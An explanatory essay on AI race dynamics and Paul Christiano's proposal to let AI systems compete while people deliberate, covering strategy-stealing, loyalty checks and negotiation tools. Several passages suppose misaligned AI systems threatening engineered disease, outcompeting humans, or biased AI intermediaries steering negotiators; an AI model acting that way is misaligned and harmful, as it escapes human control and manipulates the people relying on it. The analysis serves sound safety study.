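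An outsider who learns mainly by copying the leaders would slow down when they did, so the eight months would last longer. Amodei would also keep US export controls to preserve the lead over China while seeking cooperation on safety. The US and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. To slow down for longer than the lead lasts, the members need the outsider's agreement. Fudenberg and Koh think their results could also apply to competition between the United States and China, so the outsider might agree if it feared the same disaster.

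Delay also harms people whom better AI would have helped. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Suppose slowing down for a year postpones treatments that would save 200,000 lives, but reduces the risk of a disaster that would kill 100 million people. The delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers that risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about whether to delay.

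The delay may do less harm than its length suggests. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and Amodei's proposal would not stop new ones from appearing. New medicines also have to go through trials in patients, which take years whether or not AI designed the drug. Other benefits, such as better software, would probably be held back for nearly the full length of the delay.

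## Could AI systems do the competing while people take their time?

An agreement to slow down gives people time only while rivals keep to it. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people could take their time even as competition continues, by having AI systems compete on their behalf and deciding later what to do with whatever the systems had won. He called this decoupling deliberation from competition.

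Christiano has in mind years of deliberation, in which people work out what they want, learn from each other and settle disagreements. He uses "competition" to mean everything from making money and running political campaigns to fighting wars. He worries that competition changes the people who take part. They may delegate to whichever AI is available first, and adopt the ideas that spread best instead of the ones they would believe after careful thought.

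Suppose two countries disagree about how much of life machines should run. To pause the competition, they would have to stop arming and stop any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Under decoupling, each country would tell its AI systems to build industry, invest the profits and defend its territory. Its citizens could meanwhile debate for ten years before telling the systems how to use their gains. Christiano treats a pause as the special case in which people finish deliberating before they start to compete.

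Long-term investors already take their time while trading algorithms compete with each other. Those investors lose very little to the faster traders, but a country whose AI systems lost to a rival's might have no decisions left to make.

### What decoupling requires

The AI systems must do what their users intend, or people will end up competing with their own machines. Christiano is not confident that developers can achieve this soon. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. He also wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. In 2021 he saw decoupling as a stopgap in case pausing proved too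 hard, but it now seems that people may need a pause before they can safely try decoupling.

People also need protection from the contest while they think. An AI system that cares nothing for human life could threaten to release an engineered disease or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on, and people can't make an equivalent threat against it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines how competition could lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a change that nobody chose. Assadi argues that a world government, strong cooperation between many states, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent this. Decoupling without a wider agreement would have to rely mostly on defenders having a strong advantage, and the evidence from cybersecurity suggests that they can't count on one.

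Some critics doubt that people would stay in charge. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses plans that let AI systems take charge and hope for a good result. Decoupling is meant to differ because the systems only gather resources and people keep the final say. But Mowshowitz thinks the alternatives to a handover proposed so far are either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

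### Can people copy a rival's strategy?

Decoupling also requires that people lose little by leaving their goals open. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) assumes that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the distant future, a group of people of similar size has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources, such as money or computing power, that people can later put to many uses.

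The name comes from game theory. In some board games an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

Suppose an AI with unwanted goals owns 1% of the world's wealth and earns 10% a year by building data centres. The people who own the other 99% could have their own AI systems build data centres in the same way and keep the profits. Each side's share would stay the same however long people took to decide how to use the money.

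Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, but considers it close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point. One way is that people also want to enjoy their wealth now. If the AI with 1% devotes everything to gaining future influence while people devote a tenth of what they own, the AI contributes about 9% of the resources going to that goal.

A reckless rival may also have strategies that a careful one can't use. In one example, companies A and B are racing to build a powerful AI. Company A considers a disaster worse than losing, while B cares only about winning.

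| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Disaster | 0 | 0 |

Company A moves first, then company B. On its turn, each can surrender, wait, or take a dangerous shortcut that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning. B will take the shortcut if it gets the chance, because 60% is better than 50%. Surrendering is worth 2 to A, and taking the shortcut is worth 1.8. Waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, because B would then take the shortcut. So A surrenders at once, and B wins without taking any risk. A can't make the same threat because carrying it out would hurt A too much.

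Some defenders of the assumption reply that if people could reliably align AI, they would mostly compete for long-run resources, where one side's gain is close to the other's loss, so threats of mutual destruction would matter less. Christiano also notes that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of having to copy it. Both replies seem weaker if a small group could cause a global catastrophe before anyone could act.

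### Obedience and the cost of loyalty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long debated these questions with Christiano, raised a different problem in the discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption*. An obedient AI may defer to people even when they are mistaken, and it could then lose to a system that pursues its own goals without interference. People may also not understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it.

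Christiano answered that the user's instruction would be broader than "start a car company", and closer to making money and keeping the user in control of the company and its profits. Dai replied that Christiano had earlier described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Dai thought Christiano seemed to rely on narrow wishes to argue that such systems were safe, and on broad ones to argue that they could compete. Christiano said that the narrow examples described systems used in one step of training, while the finished system would have as much knowledge about valuable resources as any rival.

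This partly answers Dai's objection, because a broad instruction lets the AI use strategies its owner would never have thought of. But the owner then has to trust that a strategy nobody understands keeps people in control. Research staff face the same difficulty when they supervise thousands of agents.

Keeping an AI loyal may also slow the growth of its wealth. An AI that serves people for decades will have to replace itself with better versions many times, and check each time that the new version is still loyal. A rival that doesn't need its successors to keep its goals can skip the checks. Suppose both begin with equal wealth, but the checks reduce the loyal system's growth from 10% a year to 9%. After ten years the loyal system would still have about 48% of their combined wealth. After fifty years it would have 39%. People would therefore lose much less by deliberating for ten years than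 for fifty, unless the checks came to require fewer resources or an agreement bound the rival to do them too.

### When the contest reaches the people who are thinking

People usually need to talk to deliberate, and talking gives them a chance to manipulate each other. Each country in the earlier example could use AI to find the messages most likely to change the other's mind. A country that feared this might rush to improve its own AI, or hand over its decisions before it was ready. The contest would then determine what people believed as well as what they owned.

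Christiano doubts that anyone can completely separate deliberation from competition here. The countries could deliberate separately for a long time, but they would learn less from each other and might be hostile when they met again. They could agree to ban some kinds of manipulation, though they would first have to define it. Such rules would also hurt some groups. For example, a limit on political advertising hurts those with the most money to spend on it, so they have a reason to resist the limit while they can.

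Slow talks also give one side time to pull ahead and lose interest in a deal. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win control of a resource worth 100, and are negotiating a deal in which the winner gives the loser 20. Each expects to pay 10 on average and receive 10, so if both fear ending up with nothing, both should sign. But if they are still negotiating a year later, when one has a 90% chance of winning, that country expects to pay 18 and receive 2, so it refuses.

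Christiano suggests that the two sides quickly make a minimal agreement and leave the details for later. They could agree not to look at the results of the contest until they have a fuller bargain, or to divide the winnings according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to beforehand. He admits these ideas are strange. Hiding the result would be especially hard for countries, because their citizens would notice whether they were becoming rich or poor.

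The AI systems may also need answers that only their users can give. For example, a country's defence system might be able to prevent an attack by reading every citizen's private messages. The citizens may never have considered whether they would accept this, and the system can't wait ten years for them to decide. They could set limits in advance, as a hospital can for its security software, but rivals will keep finding situations that the limits don't cover. One reader of Christiano's proposal expected people to become overwhelmed fairly soon unless something strongly limited the competition itself.

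### Does competition keep people sensible?

Competition can also correct bad thinking. A company that ignores evidence tends to lose customers, and a government that believes its own propaganda may lose a war. If AI systems guaranteed everyone's share of resources, people could hold foolish beliefs indefinitely without being worse off for it. Christiano calls his proposal double-edged for this reason, though he still favours it on balance.

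Dai was more worried, and suggested that people may have learned to reason well only because of competition. Modern standards of evidence came largely from the European Enlightenment, and in Dai's account other societies adopted them mainly because they were conquered, feared conquest or wanted the same standard of living. Without that pressure, these standards might drift like fashions in clothing, since people often express beliefs to show loyalty or intelligence. New technology can also cause drift, and Dai's examples were cable news and social media.

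Christiano saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck in bad ways of thinking. Dai replied that although nobody can observe the distant future, standards were visibly getting worse. He had seen people judge arguments by the speaker's race or sex, and people close to him had become certain that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen.

They also disagreed about how much was at stake. Dai thought poor deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might prevent perhaps half of the easier failures and few of the harder ones.

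By Christiano's figures, removing the discipline of competition would lead to a loss of about five percentage points. Decoupling would still be worthwhile if competition did more damage than that to people's values. If Dai is right that the total loss exceeds 50%, and competition could prevent half of it, then removing competition would account for a loss of over 25 points. Neither figure was measured, so they mainly show why two people who accept much of the same argument can disagree about the proposal. Dai also pointed out that Christiano's low estimate depends on nearly everyone eventually recovering from bad ideas, and asked what would make them do so.

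Their views were closer on the danger that people might adopt a bad idea and then ask their AI systems to make it permanent. This was one of Christiano's largest worries about a world with aligned AI, and he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. He also suggested keeping forms of competition that do less harm, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

### How many years would people get?

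When Christiano made the proposal, he imagined people would have ten years or more to deliberate, perhaps a generation. When questioned, he conceded that this might not be realistic. AI systems might think a million times faster than people, and could reach important bargains long before people had properly begun to debate.

His best guess was that AI-speed agreements would come first, so that slow people wouldn't lose their share. Many people could then take years or decades to decide what to do with theirs. He didn't think even this version was very likely.

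He was less worried about delay. In a discussion of space settlement, he estimated that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the long-run value, so ten years would lose a hundred-millionth. If those years reduced the loss from poor deliberation by just one percentage point, the gain would be a million times the loss from delay. This comparison leaves out the people who might die while waiting for better medicine. More importantly, it depends on everyone waiting, because a group that waits alone may find that others have already taken the resources.

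### Using AI to deliberate faster

If people can't get ten years, they might use AI to get more of their thinking done in the time they have. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes building such tools early to help humanity avoid catastrophes it couldn't recover from. Some would forecast events, check facts or help people think through moral questions. Others would help groups negotiate or verify that each side was keeping its promises.

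A forecast that both sides trusted could reduce the pressure to rush. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms gained from slowing down if the yearly risk of disaster was above about 8%. If they disagreed about the risk, a trusted forecast of 12% would show both that slowing down together was worthwhile. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a future in which people could get an estimate as good as a top human forecaster's as easily as they now search the web. They could also ask for detailed scenarios showing where a decision might lead.

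Negotiators run short of time partly because they have too many possible deals to consider. With ten issues and three options for each, there are 59,049 combinations. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost 25 working weeks. AI could check them all against each side's priorities and show people the few that both sides might prefer to no deal.

Each side may be reluctant to reveal those priorities. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests giving them to a secure AI intermediary that would not pass them on. This removes one reason for secrecy, though a side could still exaggerate its demands to get a better deal. Both sides would also have to trust the intermediary to be neutral, because a biased one could steer them towards a bad deal, much as the AI advisers in Anthropic's study swayed experts' research decisions.

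A negotiator, unlike a trader or a missile crew, doesn't usually win by finishing first, because the deal needs the other side's consent. So when both sides use faster tools, both can save time. Forethought adds that one organisation can start building these tools without waiting for its rivals to agree, whereas slowing down dangerous research often requires consensus. Gaining even a few months might matter if it meant that a way to verify an agreement was ready before the technology the agreement was supposed to control.

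But the same tools could help a small group seize power or help someone make credible threats. They could also let people make binding commitments before they understand the consequences, the danger that worried Christiano and Dai.

Forethought proposes these tools but doesn't test them. The water contamination experiment suggests that a negotiator who started with an AI's summary of a dispute might understand it sooner but question it less. But the participants worked alone and nobody had to live with the result, so the experiment can't show whether AI would help rival groups reach a lasting agreement.

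### What still takes time

Suppose a treaty takes 24 months to conclude. Officials spend 10 of them gathering information and drafting, 8 consulting legislatures and the public, and 6 on trial inspections. If AI cuts the information gathering and drafting to one month, the treaty takes 15 months. But if the technology it covers is now changing twice as fast, it changes as much in those 15 months as it used to in 30. The treaty would be further behind the technology than before, even though the negotiators had finished nine months sooner.

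The next question is whether the consultations and inspections could be faster too. People often wait because they need evidence about each other, and better tools can provide it sooner. Imagine that there is a 50% chance that a rival is secretly breaking an agreement. If it is, inspectors have a chance d of finding a violation in any month. After t months in which they find nothing:

**chance that the rival is cheating = (1 − d)^t ÷ (1 + (1 − d)^t)**

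| Months without a violation | If inspectors would find 10% of cheaters a month | If AI raises this to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 20% |
| 6 | 35% | 2% |
| 12 | 22% | Less than 0.1% |

With the better inspections, two months provide about as much reassurance as a year did before. Here faster understanding really does replace elapsed time.

AI can't show whether an agreement will hold before the evidence exists. A rival may keep an agreement until it faces an election, a recession or a chance to win outright. Inspectors can't learn how it will behave in those situations until one arises, although forecasts might help. If such situations arise only every few years, the parties will have to wait that long to learn how strong the agreement is.

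Consultation also gives people a chance to form opinions and have a say in the decision. If 10,000 people respond to a government proposal, an official who spends three minutes on each reply needs 500 hours, while AI could summarise them all in minutes. But people need time to hear about the proposal, discuss it with others and decide what they think before they reply. An AI model might predict their answers accurately, but they could reasonably refuse to accept a decision that nobody had asked them about.

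People can also change their views in ways that a summary doesn't speed up. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, better briefings might have helped Robert Kennedy and his colleagues see the alternatives sooner, but they would still have had to argue with each other and reconsider their first views. On a larger scale, Christiano says that the moral changes people trust most have come from many people talking, gradually revising their norms and raising new generations. Nobody knows how much of that process AI could safely shorten.

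Rivals could combine fast and slow methods. AI could help them reach a limited agreement within weeks, for example to allow inspections and guarantee the loser a minimum share. They could set it to expire after a few years unless they renewed it. They would then have to reconsider the question with experience of the agreement, and a mistake made in a hurry would be less likely to become permanent.
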